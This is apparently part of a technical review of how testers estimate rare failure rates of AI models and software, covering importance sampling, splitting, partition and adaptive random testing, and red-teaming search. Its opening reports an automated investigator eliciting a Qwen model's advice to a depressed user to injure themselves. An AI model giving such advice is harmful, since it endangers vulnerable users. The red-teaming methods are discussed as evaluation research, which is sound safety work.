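Search can find realistic failures. Schwettmann describes an investigator that wrote a message from an anxious, depressed user asking for help, and the target, a Qwen model, told the user to injure themselves. Real people send requests for help like this one. Schwettmann adds that such investigators don't show how likely a situation is in real use, and that Transluce is building simulated users to help estimate this.

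## The case for searching and then correcting the estimate

A search inflates the count of failures, but testers can sometimes calculate by how much. If a search made a prompt 500,000 times as likely as it is in ordinary use, a failure on that prompt should count as one 500,000th of a failure. Testers who record these factors could find rare failures and also estimate how often they happen. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) argue in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that engineers need to know how likely a crash is to decide what to fix first, and that a search for any crash at all does not measure this.

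### How reweighting works

The failure frequency is p = Σ Q(x) · f(x), where Q(x) is the probability that users send input x and f(x) is the chance that the model fails on it. Suppose testers draw their inputs from some other distribution G, called the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by G(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ G(x) · [f(x) · Q(x)/G(x)].

The right-hand side is the average of the bracket when x comes from G. So testers can draw n inputs from G, run each one, and compute

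estimate = (1/n) · Σ (result of test i) · Q(xᵢ)/G(xᵢ),

where the result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. This is importance sampling, and the ratio Q(x)/G(x) is the weight of a test. The expected value of the estimate is exactly p on one condition: G must give some probability to every failing input that users might send. If G can never produce an input, that input drops out of the sum and nothing in the results reveals the gap.

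In the earlier example, users hit the severe region S once in a million inputs, and the search hits it on half its tests. If the search keeps the proportions of ordinary use within S, and we count only severe failures, each hit gets a weight of (1/1,000,000)/0.5, or 2 in 1,000,000. A run of 1,000 tests produces about 500 hits. Averaging their weights over all 1,000 tests gives the correct estimate of 1 in 1,000,000, with a standard error of about 3% of that figure. Random sampling from real use would need about a billion tests to match that precision.

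### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal for a model that gives the same result every time is

G*(x) = Q(x) · f(x) / p.

The ideal sampling distribution produces only failures, in the same proportions as users do. Every test then has weight p, the failure rate the testers are trying to find, so a single test gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this distribution, as O'Kelly and colleagues point out, because its formula contains p. Testers would also need to know in advance which inputs fail.

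*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) proves that when the result on an input varies from run to run, the best proposal is proportional to Q(x) · √f(x), where Q(x) is the probability that users send input x and f(x) is the probability that it fails. If users send two inputs equally often, and one always fails while the other fails once in 100 runs, testers should run the second a tenth as often as the first.

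Uesato and colleagues also give the best strategy for finding a single failure quickly, which is to run the most failure-prone input repeatedly. This is a very poor proposal distribution for estimating how often failures occur, because it never samples any other failure. An attacker that has learned to repeat one successful trick has the same weakness.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two requirements in a formula. Let r be the share of tests that fail. The variance of the estimate, divided by p², is

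(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

The first term is large when the search finds few failures. In the second term, D (the chi-squared divergence) measures how much the mix of failures in the tests differs from the mix that users encounter. D is zero if the two mixes match and very large if the search neglects a common kind of failure.

### Failures that the search rarely visits

If there is another severe region, T, which users hit once in 100,000 inputs, the true frequency of severe failures rises to 11 in a million. If the search never visits T, the estimate stays at about 1 in a million, which is 11 times too low, even with more tests.

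Suppose instead that the search visits T once in 10,000 tests on average. The estimator now satisfies the condition and is unbiased. Each hit in T has a weight of (1/100,000)/(1/10,000), or 0.1, which is 50,000 times the weight of a hit in S. A run of 1,000 tests can turn out as follows.

| Hits in T | Chance | Estimate, per million (true value 11) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | about 1 |
| One | 9.0% | about 101 |
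| Two or more | 0.5% | about 201 or more |

The estimates average 11 per million over many runs, but no single run gives an estimate close to that. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. In their formula, the first term is about 1 and the second is about 8,300, so hitting S more often would hardly reduce the error.

This proposal still needs far fewer tests than random sampling from real use: about 830,000 rather than about 9 million to bring the standard error down to 10%. But testers who stop at 1,000 usually get no sign that they stopped too early. In the 90% of runs that miss T, the usual calculation gives a standard error of about 3%, so the testers would report an estimate of 1 in a million, give or take 3%.

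Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this check is unreliable in general. For any tolerance a tester chooses, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance, even if the proposal fits badly. The sample size in their proof is extremely large, but in a simulated example the check misleads testers within a million draws.

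Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking what share of the total weight comes from the heaviest test. Among the failing tests in the example, that share is about 0.2% if the run misses T and 99% if it hits T once. So a high share appears as a warning only in runs that have already found T. They give a similar counterexample themselves.

They also work out roughly how many tests importance sampling needs. For rare failures, the number is about e^L, where L is the average of

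ln[(Q(x)/p) / G(x)]

over the failures that users meet. With the ideal proposal, L is zero and one test is enough. If G is the operating distribution, e^L is 1/p, the familiar number of tests to first failure. If G never visits T, L is infinite. If it visits T once in 10,000 tests, e^L is about 3,400. That is only a rough guide, since 71% of runs of that length would still miss T. Because L averages logarithms, it also gives less influence to rare, very large weights than the variance does. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a case in which L is finite although the variance is infinite.

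### Effective sample size

Testers often summarise the quality of a weighted sample by its effective sample size, the number of ordinary samples that would give an equally precise estimate. The exact value is usually impossible to calculate, so they use

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If all n weights are equal, this gives n. If one weight dwarfs the rest, it gives about 1.

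*Monte Carlo*, a lecture by Owen (2018), shows how quickly the effective sample size can fall. Its example estimates the chance that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. Owen first made every task four times as long on average, which produced plenty of late projects. But 10,000 samples had an effective size of only 4.9, and one of them had 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 samples, the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 1%, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary sampling.

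A low effective sample size is a useful warning that an estimate may be unreliable, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is reliable. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) points out that the formula ignores which event the tester wants to estimate, and that the same weighted sample can give a very good estimate for one event and a very bad one for another. The formula also can't detect infinite variance.

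The S and T example illustrates both faults. Suppose the tests outside S look like ordinary use, except for an occasional test in T. If S is the only severe region, the formula gives about 500 for 1,000 tests that are really worth a billion. If T is also severe, the formula still gives about 500, whether or not the run finds T.

One safeguard, which Owen calls a defensive mixture, is to mix some ordinary samples into the proposal. If a tenth of the tests come from the operating distribution, no weight can exceed 10, and the variance can't be much more than ten times that of ordinary sampling. The mixture guarantees that the estimator covers T, but if the search never reaches T, the ordinary samples hit it only once in a million tests. Testers can also build a proposal with one component for each kind of failure they know about. Owen mentions work on electrical grids with about 5,000 ways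 to fail. Neither safeguard helps much with a rare failure that nobody has thought of.

### Multilevel splitting

Another way to estimate a tiny probability is to break it into a product of larger ones. Suppose every test receives a score for how close it came to failing, and a failure is a score above some limit. Testers set a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_k, ending at that limit. Then

p = P(score > L₁) · P(score > L₂ | score > L₁) · … · P(score > L_k | score > L_{k−1}).

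If there are six levels and one test in ten passes each level from the one before, the product is one in a million.

To estimate the factors, testers might begin with 1,000 inputs from the operating distribution. They record the share that scores above the first level, discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. They then change each copy at random, rejecting any change that takes it back below the level, and repeat the process at the next level. If the 1,000 samples at each level were independent, 6,000 tests would give a standard error of about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need over 18 million tests to match that. In practice, the copies resemble one another, and checking the changes takes extra tests.

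Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021), in *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time*, trace the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris, who credited the idea to John von Neumann. Kahn and Harris wanted to know how often particles get through nuclear shielding. A simulation can copy a particle that has made it partway through the shielding and let each copy continue at random.

The levels work best when each has the same chance of being passed, but testers rarely know where those levels are. The adaptive version sets each level from the current scores, for instance by keeping the best three quarters. At that rate, it takes 48 rounds to reach a probability of one in a million. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, prove that with enough samples the adaptive version is as precise as choosing the best levels beforehand.

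Splitting, like evolutionary red-teaming, copies promising prompts and alters them, but its random changes have to follow a rule that keeps inputs in the proportions of ordinary use. A model that rewrites prompts to make them more harmful breaks that rule, so the share of prompts that survive each round has no known relation to what users send. Like guided search, splitting also depends on near-misses. If the score ranks inputs near T too low, the method will probably discard them in an early round and underestimate the total.

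### Two demonstrations in simulators

Uesato and colleagues tested importance sampling on two kinds of agent trained by reinforcement learning. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if the body fell. Testers could choose only the starting condition, which was the shape of the track for the car and the initial pose for the body.

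The main difficulty was finding failures to learn from. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a failure predictor on data from earlier versions of the agent, which had failed much more often. To find failures, they drew a batch of starting conditions, ran the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed.

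To estimate the failure frequency, they drew starting conditions from the normal distribution and accepted each with a probability that rose with its predicted risk. They ran the accepted ones and gave each failure a weight inversely proportional to its chance of acceptance. This method requires only that samples from Q(x) be easy to generate in large numbers, so it works without a formula for Q(x).

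| Median agent for search, 95% confidence for estimates | Random sampling | With failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: episodes to first failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: episodes to first failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: episodes to estimate frequency within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: episodes to estimate frequency within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor made the search about 3,100 times more efficient but estimation only 34 times more efficient, because a search needs just one failure while an estimate has to cover all the common kinds. Uesato and colleagues also ran 5 million ordinary driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, so the estimates could be checked. The comparison is good evidence that the method worked on these agents. However, the method relied on the final agents failing in much the same ways as the earlier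 ones, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will often be too low if the predictor underrates some failures.

O'Kelly and colleagues estimated how often an automated car would come dangerously close to a collision on a simulated stretch of Californian highway. Models trained on recordings of real traffic controlled the five other cars on the road. Each drive was scored by its shortest time to collision.

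They built the proposal with the cross-entropy method. In each round, the method runs a batch of simulations, selects the most dangerous (here the worst 1%), and shifts the proposal towards similar conditions. The final proposal tended to box in the tested car and make the cars behind it about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling.

The estimates improved less clearly. For a controller that used laser sensors, the strictest definition of danger gave these results:

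| Method | Simulations | Estimate per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary sampling | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

The third row leaves out the 500,000 simulations used to learn the proposal. Had those gone to ordinary sampling, the standard error would have been about half that of importance sampling. For a second controller, which used camera images, learning the proposal took only about 20,000 simulations. The estimate took another 50,000, and the standard errors were lower at three of four danger thresholds.

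However, the corrected estimates for this controller were below the ordinary ones at all four thresholds, in one case by more than half. This may be chance, since the four comparisons share the same simulations, but under-coverage would produce the same pattern. Owen gives a simple example of this error with the cross-entropy method. A failure occurs if either of two random numbers exceeds 6, but the proposal moves towards only one of these two kinds of failure, so the estimate is about half the true value. Cérou and Guyader warn that when a rare event has more than one likely cause, importance sampling can do worse than ordinary sampling.

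### Why most attacks can't be reweighted

In both simulators, the researchers controlled the distribution of inputs. To reweight a red-team prompt, testers need to know Q(x), the chance that a user sends it, and G(x), the chance that the search produces it, but they usually know neither.

Testers don't know the probability that a person rewording refused prompts will write any particular one. An auditor model that plans each attempt after reading its earlier conversations could reach the same prompt by countless routes, and G(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all those routes. G(x) is easier to calculate for an attacker model that writes a single prompt from fixed instructions, because testers can multiply the probabilities of the prompt's tokens.

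Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, show that testers can also design a search with reweighting in mind. They turned a gradient attack into a random walk that, in the long run, visits each input with probability proportional to

Q(x) · exp(score(x)/τ),

where a smaller τ makes the search more aggressive. An attacker trained with a KL penalty has an ideal distribution of the same form, with the reference model in place of Q and β in place of τ.

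Finding Q(x) is harder. A log records the prompts users have sent, but it doesn't give the probability of a new one, and almost every long prompt is new. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) list the need for exact input probabilities as one drawback of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton met that need by using artificial inputs, drawing each token independently from a known distribution.

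A language model could stand in for Q, but small errors multiply over a long prompt. If it overstates the probability of each token by 10%, the weight of a 100-token prompt will be about 14,000 times too high.

Even with perfect probabilities, many attacks would contribute almost nothing to the estimate. A user typing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular meaningless string of 20 tokens about once in 10^94 tries, so an attack that depends on that string correctly gets a weight of practically zero. But if every failure the search finds is like this, the estimate will be close to zero however often ordinary prompts cause failures. A search that adapts to its own results can also bias the estimate if the weights don't account for every change.

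Reweighting is more practical when the prompt stays fixed and only the model's reply varies. Yang and colleagues sample replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. Testers can compute the probability of every token under both versions, so they can calculate the weights exactly. This method estimates the probability that one prompt elicits misbehavior, but testers would still need to know how often users send prompts like it.

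Developers with a large log could instead adapt Uesato and colleagues' method, which needs neither Q(x) nor G(x). Suppose a lightweight classifier screens 10 million logged messages, of which about 10 fall in S and 100 in T. It selects every message that resembles S and a random 1 in 10,000 of the rest, which leaves about 1,010 messages to test. To estimate the failure rate, developers count each failure in S once and any other failure 10,000 times, then divide the total by 10 million. If the classifier doesn't recognise T, all 100 messages in T have a 99% chance of going untested together.

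## Do failures cluster enough for guidance to help?

A tester can beat random sampling only if something about an input helps predict whether it will fail. If failing inputs were scattered at random, no choice of tests would do better than drawing at random without repeats. A tester can gain an advantage when failing inputs lie close together or share some visible feature. Software researchers have been measuring this advantage since the 1980s, first for testers who divide the inputs into classes before testing, and later for testers who keep each new test away from the old ones.

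### Dividing the inputs into classes

Partition testing divides the possible inputs into classes that don't overlap and runs at least one test in each. The classes might correspond to features in the program's specification, or to the paths that inputs take through its code. Like guided search, partition testing depends on knowing something about where failures lie, but it isn't guided search in the strict sense, because the tester fixes the plan before seeing any results. Ideally, the inputs in a class either all fail or all pass, so a single test shows which.

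Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the debate to two textbooks of the late 1970s. One called random testing "probably the poorest" method there was, and the other recommended it for a program's final tests. Let θ be the overall failure rate, which here means the share of all possible inputs that fail. As before, n random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^n. If class i has failure rate θᵢ and receives nᵢ tests, the chance for partition testing is

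1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ · (1 − θ₂)^n₂ · … · (1 − θ_k)^n_k.

In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing by simulation. Their simulated programs had 25 or 50 classes. Partition testing ran one test in each class, and random testing used the same total number of tests. Each class had a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98%, and all the others had rates below 4.9%. In a further comparison, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, even though these conditions should suit partition testing, since one test in a high-failure class nearly always exposes it. Random testing was therefore more efficient if drawing up the classes added more than 28% to the effort per test.

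Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this result so counterintuitive that they looked for conditions where it would fail. They varied the number of classes, the share of faulty ones and how uniform each class was. Partition testing was always more effective, but random testing was never less than 80% as effective.

Their simplest model shows why the gap is small. Suppose the inputs are divided into 50 classes of equal size, one input in 1,000 fails, and all the failures are in one class. That class has a failure rate of 5%, so partition testing with one test per class has a 5% chance of finding a failure, compared with 4.9% for 50 random tests. Concentrating the failures in one class hardly helps, because 49 of the 50 partition tests still go to classes with no failures. The advantage becomes large only when the number of classes is close to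 1/θ, where θ is the overall failure rate, and even then random testing is 63% as effective.

Hamlet and Taylor did find that partition testing was clearly better in a model with 24 "hidden" classes, one exposed class and a low overall failure rate, if each hidden class had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input. If the chance was only 0.1%, random testing was significantly better. They concluded that partitioning helps only by putting more tests where failures can occur. They recommended "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that the least experienced programmer wrote, that changed late, or that makes its designer uneasy.

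The same is true of the severe region S from the earlier example, which users hit once in a million inputs. Suppose one input in 10,000 is a question about dangerous chemistry, and 1% of those questions fall in S. A tester who groups these questions into one class and runs one test from it has a 1% chance of hitting S, compared with one in a million for a random test. If the tester divides prompts by length instead, S may be spread evenly across the classes, and the division would not improve the chance of hitting it.

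Weyuker and Jeng published the first formal analysis in 1991. According to Chen, Tse and Yu, it showed that partition testing can be much better or much worse than random testing. For example, suppose a tester divides the inputs into two classes, one with 1% of them and the other with 99%, and runs one test in each. If 1% of all inputs fail and they fill the small class, the partition tests are certain to find a failure, while two random tests have about a 2% chance. If the failing inputs are all in the large class, the test in the small class can't find one, and the chance for the partition tests falls to about 1%, half that of two random tests.

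In both the simulations and the formal analysis, partition testing clearly outperforms random sampling when at least one class has a high failure rate and random sampling would give it few tests.

### Allocations that never do worse

Testers usually don't know which classes have high failure rates, so they may want to divide up their tests in a way that can't lower their chance of finding a failure. Chen and Yu proved in the 1990s that proportional sampling, which gives each class a number of tests proportional to its size, is always at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failing inputs are. In 2000, they proved that no other allocation guarantees this for every program.

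The first proof uses the fact that a geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. Under proportional sampling, the chance that all n tests pass is the nth power of a weighted geometric mean of the classes' pass rates. Under random testing, it is the nth power of their weighted arithmetic mean. Proportional sampling is therefore never more likely than random testing to find no failures.

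With 100 tests in the two-class example, one would go to the small class and 99 to the large one. If the failures fill the small class, this split is certain to find a failure, while random testing has a 63% chance. If the failures all lie in the large class, both methods have about a 63% chance.

The guarantee holds only if the classes don't overlap, the tester draws inputs within each class uniformly and independently, and both methods use the same number of tests. Class sizes must also allow whole numbers of tests, because rounding can leave random testing slightly ahead in unlucky cases. The guarantee covers only the chance of finding at least one failure. The expected number of failing tests is the same as with random testing.

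This kind of safety brings only small gains. In one version, the tester divides the inputs into as many equal parts as there are tests and draws one test from each. Chen, Tse and Yu report that in experiments on published programs with deliberately planted errors, this improved on random testing by 7.5% on average and 27% at best. They recommend proportional sampling only to testers who know nothing about where the failures are, and they never claimed that it was the best allocation.

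A tester who can rank the classes by failure rate, even without knowing the rates themselves, can do better. *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement* (Leung, Tse and colleagues, 2000) describes "follow-the-crowd" strategies, which sample a class more heavily the higher its failure rate. If the ranking is correct, these strategies are also never worse than random testing. If it is exactly backwards, the expected number of failing tests is no higher than with random testing and usually lower.

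Gutjahr (1999) showed that uncertainty about failure rates can favour partition testing. If the classes' failure rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing with k classes can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure. Suppose there are ten classes, each with a 1% chance that every input in it fails, and one class contains nearly all the inputs. Ten random tests will almost certainly all land in the big class, so they have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. Testing each class once gives a 9.6% chance.

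This factor depends on the assumption that a tiny class is as likely to be faulty as a huge one. That is plausible if each class runs through its own piece of code, which may or may not contain a mistake, but much less so if the classes are arbitrary slices of the inputs. Nair, James and colleagues (1998) also defended partition testing in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, arguing that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were incorrect.

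### Keeping tests apart

Adaptive random testing assumes only that failing inputs tend to be neighbours, and doesn't require classes. *Adaptive Random Testing: the ART of Test Case Diversity* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2010) reviews the evidence for this assumption. In 1993, for example, Bishop examined faults in control functions for nuclear reactors and found that virtually all of them produced failures in one connected "blob" of inputs. Other researchers found failures in narrow strips. If a program checks whether x + y is greater than 3 when it should check whether it is greater than 4, it fails on every pair of numbers whose sum is between 3 and 4. Failures can also be isolated points, though these seem to be less common. All the evidence comes from programs whose inputs are numbers.

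The standard algorithm of Chen, Leung and Mak works as follows:

1. Run one random input.
2. Draw ten new candidates at random.
3. For each candidate, measure the distance to the nearest input already tested.
4. Run the candidate for which this distance is greatest, and discard the other nine.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a test fails.

Keeping tests apart can help when failures cluster. Suppose that inputs run from 0 to 1,000 and that the failing ones form a single interval of length 10. A pass at 500 rules out every such interval that contains 500. A second pass at 501 would rule out only a tenth as many new intervals, since most intervals that contain 501 also contain 500. A second pass at 520 would rule out as many as the first did. If the failures were scattered points instead, the tester would learn nothing about 501 from a pass at 500, so keeping the tests apart would not help.

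Chen, Leung and Mak tried the algorithm on their twelve numerical programs, which had 30 to 200 statements and three to nine planted errors each. On nine programs, it needed 34% to 52% fewer tests to find the first failure. On *Airy*, the number fell from 1,381 to 799. The reduction was 11% on one program and less than 2% on the last two. In an earlier study of twelve programs, Mak had found significant gains in nine. Chen, Tse and Yu explain that the failures in the other three were scattered points.

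Other researchers spread their tests using exclusion zones or regular lattices, but none of these methods saved much more than half the tests. Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, investigated whether a better method could save more. They imagined a tester who knows the exact size, shape and orientation of a single connected failure region but not its location, with every position equally likely. Even this tester, who has more information than adaptive random testing uses, can't cut the expected number of tests needed to find the first failure by more than half.

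The interval example shows where the factor of one half comes from. The best plan places tests 10 apart, so that 100 tests cover every possible position. The failure is equally likely to turn up on any of the 100, so finding it takes 50.5 tests on average, compared with 100 for random testing. In general, one test can rule out at most a share θ of the possible positions, so the chance of success within n tests is at most nθ. The average number of tests is therefore at least about 1/(2θ), while random testing needs 1/θ on average. Chen, Kuo and colleagues add that the limit also holds for several connected regions.

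The limit applies to the average over all the places where the region might be. In a particular program, the region may lie in an area that a method tests early, which could explain why the saving for one of the twelve programs was 52%, above the limit. The limit doesn't apply to a tester who has any real information about the region's location.

### The dispute over cost

Halving the number of tests helps little if choosing them takes longer than running them. The tester compares each candidate with every earlier test, so n tests with k candidates each require about k · n²/2 distance calculations, and doubling the number of tests quadruples that number.

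Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness*, criticized adaptive random testing on this ground. They argued that earlier studies had used simulations or programs with unreasonably high failure rates, in which a failure turns up before the method has to make many distance calculations. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 faulty versions of programs, made by systematically introducing small changes to the code.

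The most extreme result came from a short program that classifies triangles. One faulty version failed about once in 66,000 inputs. Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2025), in *Adaptive Random Testing with Qgrams*, report that adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes on average to find the failure, and random testing took 10.3 milliseconds. The two methods didn't differ significantly in the number of tests they needed, so in this case the distance calculations in adaptive random testing added time with no significant benefit.

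Arcuri and Briand also worked out when the method would pay for itself if it did halve the number of tests. It would then run 1/(2θ) tests and save as many again. The time saved exceeds the time spent on distances if

time per test > k · (1/(2θ) − 1)/2 · time per distance calculation.

For the triangle program with ten candidates, a test must take about 165,000 times as long as a distance calculation for adaptive random testing to be worthwhile. Arcuri and Briand thought this highly unlikely in practice. The threshold rises as failures get rarer, so the method is least practical where testers most need help. (Böhme and Paul, in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, derive a more general limit on how much analysis a systematic method can do before random testing becomes more efficient.) For small test sets of 15 to 50 tests, where calculating distances takes little time, adaptive random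 testing was more likely than random testing to find a failure, but the chance was still low.

Bertrand Meyer's group had extended the method to object-oriented programs, and Arcuri and Briand criticised that work too. Meyer replied in *Testing insights* and conceded their main point, that testers should care about faults found per unit of time. His group's method needed fewer tests but took 1.6 times as long to find the first fault. Later work has moved in this direction, and *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) measures cost-effectiveness by the time to first failure.

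But Meyer rejected the evidence from artificial faults. He argued that changing a plus to a minus produces errors that a compiler or a simple test would catch, whereas the important faults come from a programmer's mistaken reasoning. His own group tested real, delivered software. Meyer admitted that he knew of no good studies showing that artificial faults differ from real ones in this way. If he is right, his objection also weakens the case for adaptive random testing, because Chen, Leung and Mak planted their errors.

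Biagiola and colleagues removed most of the extra computation by keeping a running count of the short sequences in earlier tests, rather than comparing each candidate with every earlier test. If the sequences are pairs of letters, the strings "aba", "abb" and "bc" give a count of two for "ab" and one each for "ba", "bb" and "bc". For each candidate, the method adds its pairs to the count and calculates the entropy, which is higher when the count is spread more evenly over many pairs. The candidate with the highest entropy becomes the next test. The work per test no longer grows with the number of earlier tests, and the method is worth using once a test takes about ten times as long as an entropy calculation.

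They first tried this on a small function that checks whether a string is a palindrome, with a planted fault whose failure rate they could adjust. They also ran a version with a 10-millisecond delay per test to imitate a slower program.

| Failure rate | Tests to first failure, random / entropy | Seconds without delay, random / entropy | Seconds with delay, random / entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 / 123 | 0.001 / 0.14 | 1.2 / 2.1 |
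| 1 in 1,000 | 985 / 168 | 0.10 / 0.46 | 13 / 3.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,542 / 1,051 | 31 / 77 | 616 / 40 |
| 1 in 66,000 | 63,816 / 6,191 | 3,103 / 5,260 | 6,038 / 2,521 |

Random testing was faster at every failure rate when the function ran at full speed. With the delay, the entropy method was faster at every failure rate except the highest.

The tenfold saving in tests far exceeds Chen and Merkel's limit, so the limit's assumptions can't hold here. A likely explanation is that this function happened to fail on high-entropy strings, so the score helped locate the failure. If so, the match between this score and this fault was lucky, and the result gives little reason to expect a tenfold saving elsewhere.

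Biagiola and colleagues' results on six real web applications were more modest. They ran each method for eight hours and measured how many of the possible steps between pages it covered, which only indirectly indicates how many faults it would find. Two versions of the entropy method covered 85% and 86% on average, compared with 83% for random testing and 82% for the distance-based method. Random testing covered the most on the two simplest applications. The paper's headline figure is that the entropy method covers four times as many "unique targets" (steps that no other method reached), but the better version averaged 1.7 such steps per run, compared with 0.4 for random testing.

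### From numbers to prompts

These experiments used ordinary software and mostly numerical inputs, so how much applies to language models can only be inferred. The partition results should carry over best, because they don't depend on distance between inputs. They require only that some recognisable kind of prompt causes failures much more often than the rest, as Perez and colleagues' questions about being invisible did. A tester who can rank topics or styles of request by risk could test the riskiest most heavily. Keeping some tests for the other kinds would reduce the number of failures missed if the ranking is wrong.

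Defining the distance between inputs is a bigger problem. Chen, Kuo and colleagues explain that a useful distance should predict whether two inputs will fail in the same way. Ordinary distance often does this for numbers. For other inputs, they suggest listing the features that affect the program's behaviour and counting how many differ between two inputs. A tester could do this with a prompt's language, topic and style, much as *Rainbow Teaming* does with its grid, but would have to guess which features matter.

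Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two prompts will both cause failures. Adding "not" to a request may turn a refusal into compliance, while a failure may persist when the request is translated into another language. Attacks that rely on a meaningless string may be isolated failures, if changing one character stops them working. Passing a test also rules out less than it does in ordinary software, because the same prompt might fail on the next try.

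The objection that comparisons take too long is much weaker for large models, however. If comparing two prompts takes a microsecond, Arcuri and Briand's threshold of 165,000 comparisons would take about a sixth of a second, and a large model often takes longer than that to reply. Writing ten candidate prompts for each one sent may take more time than comparing them.

Chen and Merkel's limit applies to testers who learn only that their earlier tests passed. Scoring near-misses gives testers more information about where the failures are, so it can save many more tests, as with Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor. But if a failure has no near-misses, and the tester has no idea which kinds of prompt are risky, spacing out the tests could at best reduce the expected number for region S from a million to about 500,000.

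## Does guidance beat random baselines at the same cost?

Guided tests usually take more resources than random ones. A trained attacker has to query the target thousands of times while it learns, and one step of a gradient search can use as much computation as generating dozens of replies. Testers could run many more random tests with the same resources. A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same budget of queries, computation or time. It also has to define "random", which in published comparisons can mean random prompts from a pool, random combinations of features, or repeated replies to one fixed prompt.

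### How much a systematic test may cost

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated how much time a systematic test can take before random testing is the better choice. They divide a program's inputs into k classes and assume that the inputs in a class either all pass or all reveal the same error, so one test settles a class. Random testing draws inputs uniformly, takes one unit of time per test, and often lands in a class it has already tested. An ideal systematic tester picks a new class every time, but takes c units per test because finding a new class requires analysis.

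The goal is to test classes that together contain a share x of all inputs. If no test fails, the program works correctly on at least that share. After n units of time, the systematic tester has covered an average share of n/(ck), while the random tester has covered

1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n,

where pᵢ is the share of inputs in class i. Random testing makes quick progress at first and then slows down, because more and more of its tests repeat old classes. With 100 equal classes and c = 2, it has covered 55% of the inputs after 80 units of time, against 40% for the systematic tester. Both reach 80% after 160 units, and from then on the systematic tester is ahead.

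For any program, random testing reaches the goal sooner on average if c is greater than about

1 / (e · x · (1 − x)),

where e is about 2.718. For x = 0.9 the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41. For x = 0.99 the limit is 37.

A systematic tester who stays below the limit can still lose. If all classes are the same size, the two methods break even when c is about −ln(1 − x)/x, which is often much lower:

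| Share of inputs to cover | Break-even cost with equal classes | Upper limit for any program |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 37 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | about 3,700 |

The break-even cost comes close to 37 only if a few huge classes contain about 97% of the inputs and an enormous number of tiny classes contain the rest. Random tests then keep landing in the huge classes. Böhme and Paul ran simulations with 1,000 classes and four patterns of class sizes, and the break-even cost for 99% coverage never exceeded 7.

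Both columns rise with x, so slow guidance is easier to justify when testers want to cover nearly everything. It is also easier to justify when they want to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time and most classes are tiny. In one simulation, most classes held less than a millionth of the inputs each, and smaller classes were more likely to fail. Random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. Each systematic test could have taken 100 times as long as a random one, and systematic testing would still have found at least as many errors in the same total time.

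Böhme and Paul also proposed a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing when the expected wait for the next new class exceeds c. On average, it takes no longer than either method alone to reach any given number of classes. With 1,000 equal classes and a c of 5, the hybrid switches after random tests have found 800 classes. It finds all 1,000 in about 2,600 units of time, compared with 5,000 for the systematic tester and about 7,500 for the random tester.

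To use this rule, testers have to recognise when a test reaches a new class. In ordinary software, they can record which path an input takes through the code. With a language model, they have to guess, perhaps by grouping prompts by topic and style. Real guided methods are also less effective than the ideal systematic tester, because trained attackers tend to repeat similar attacks.

A good search can still do better than this ideal in one respect. The systematic tester never repeats a class but doesn't know which classes are likely to fail, whereas a search that scores near-misses can target those classes. In the earlier example, where half of the search's tests land in the severe region S, the search would find S more cheaply than random tests drawn from real use even if each of its tests cost almost 500,000 times as much, provided that building the search didn't cost more than it saved.

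### Chatbots under a limit on queries

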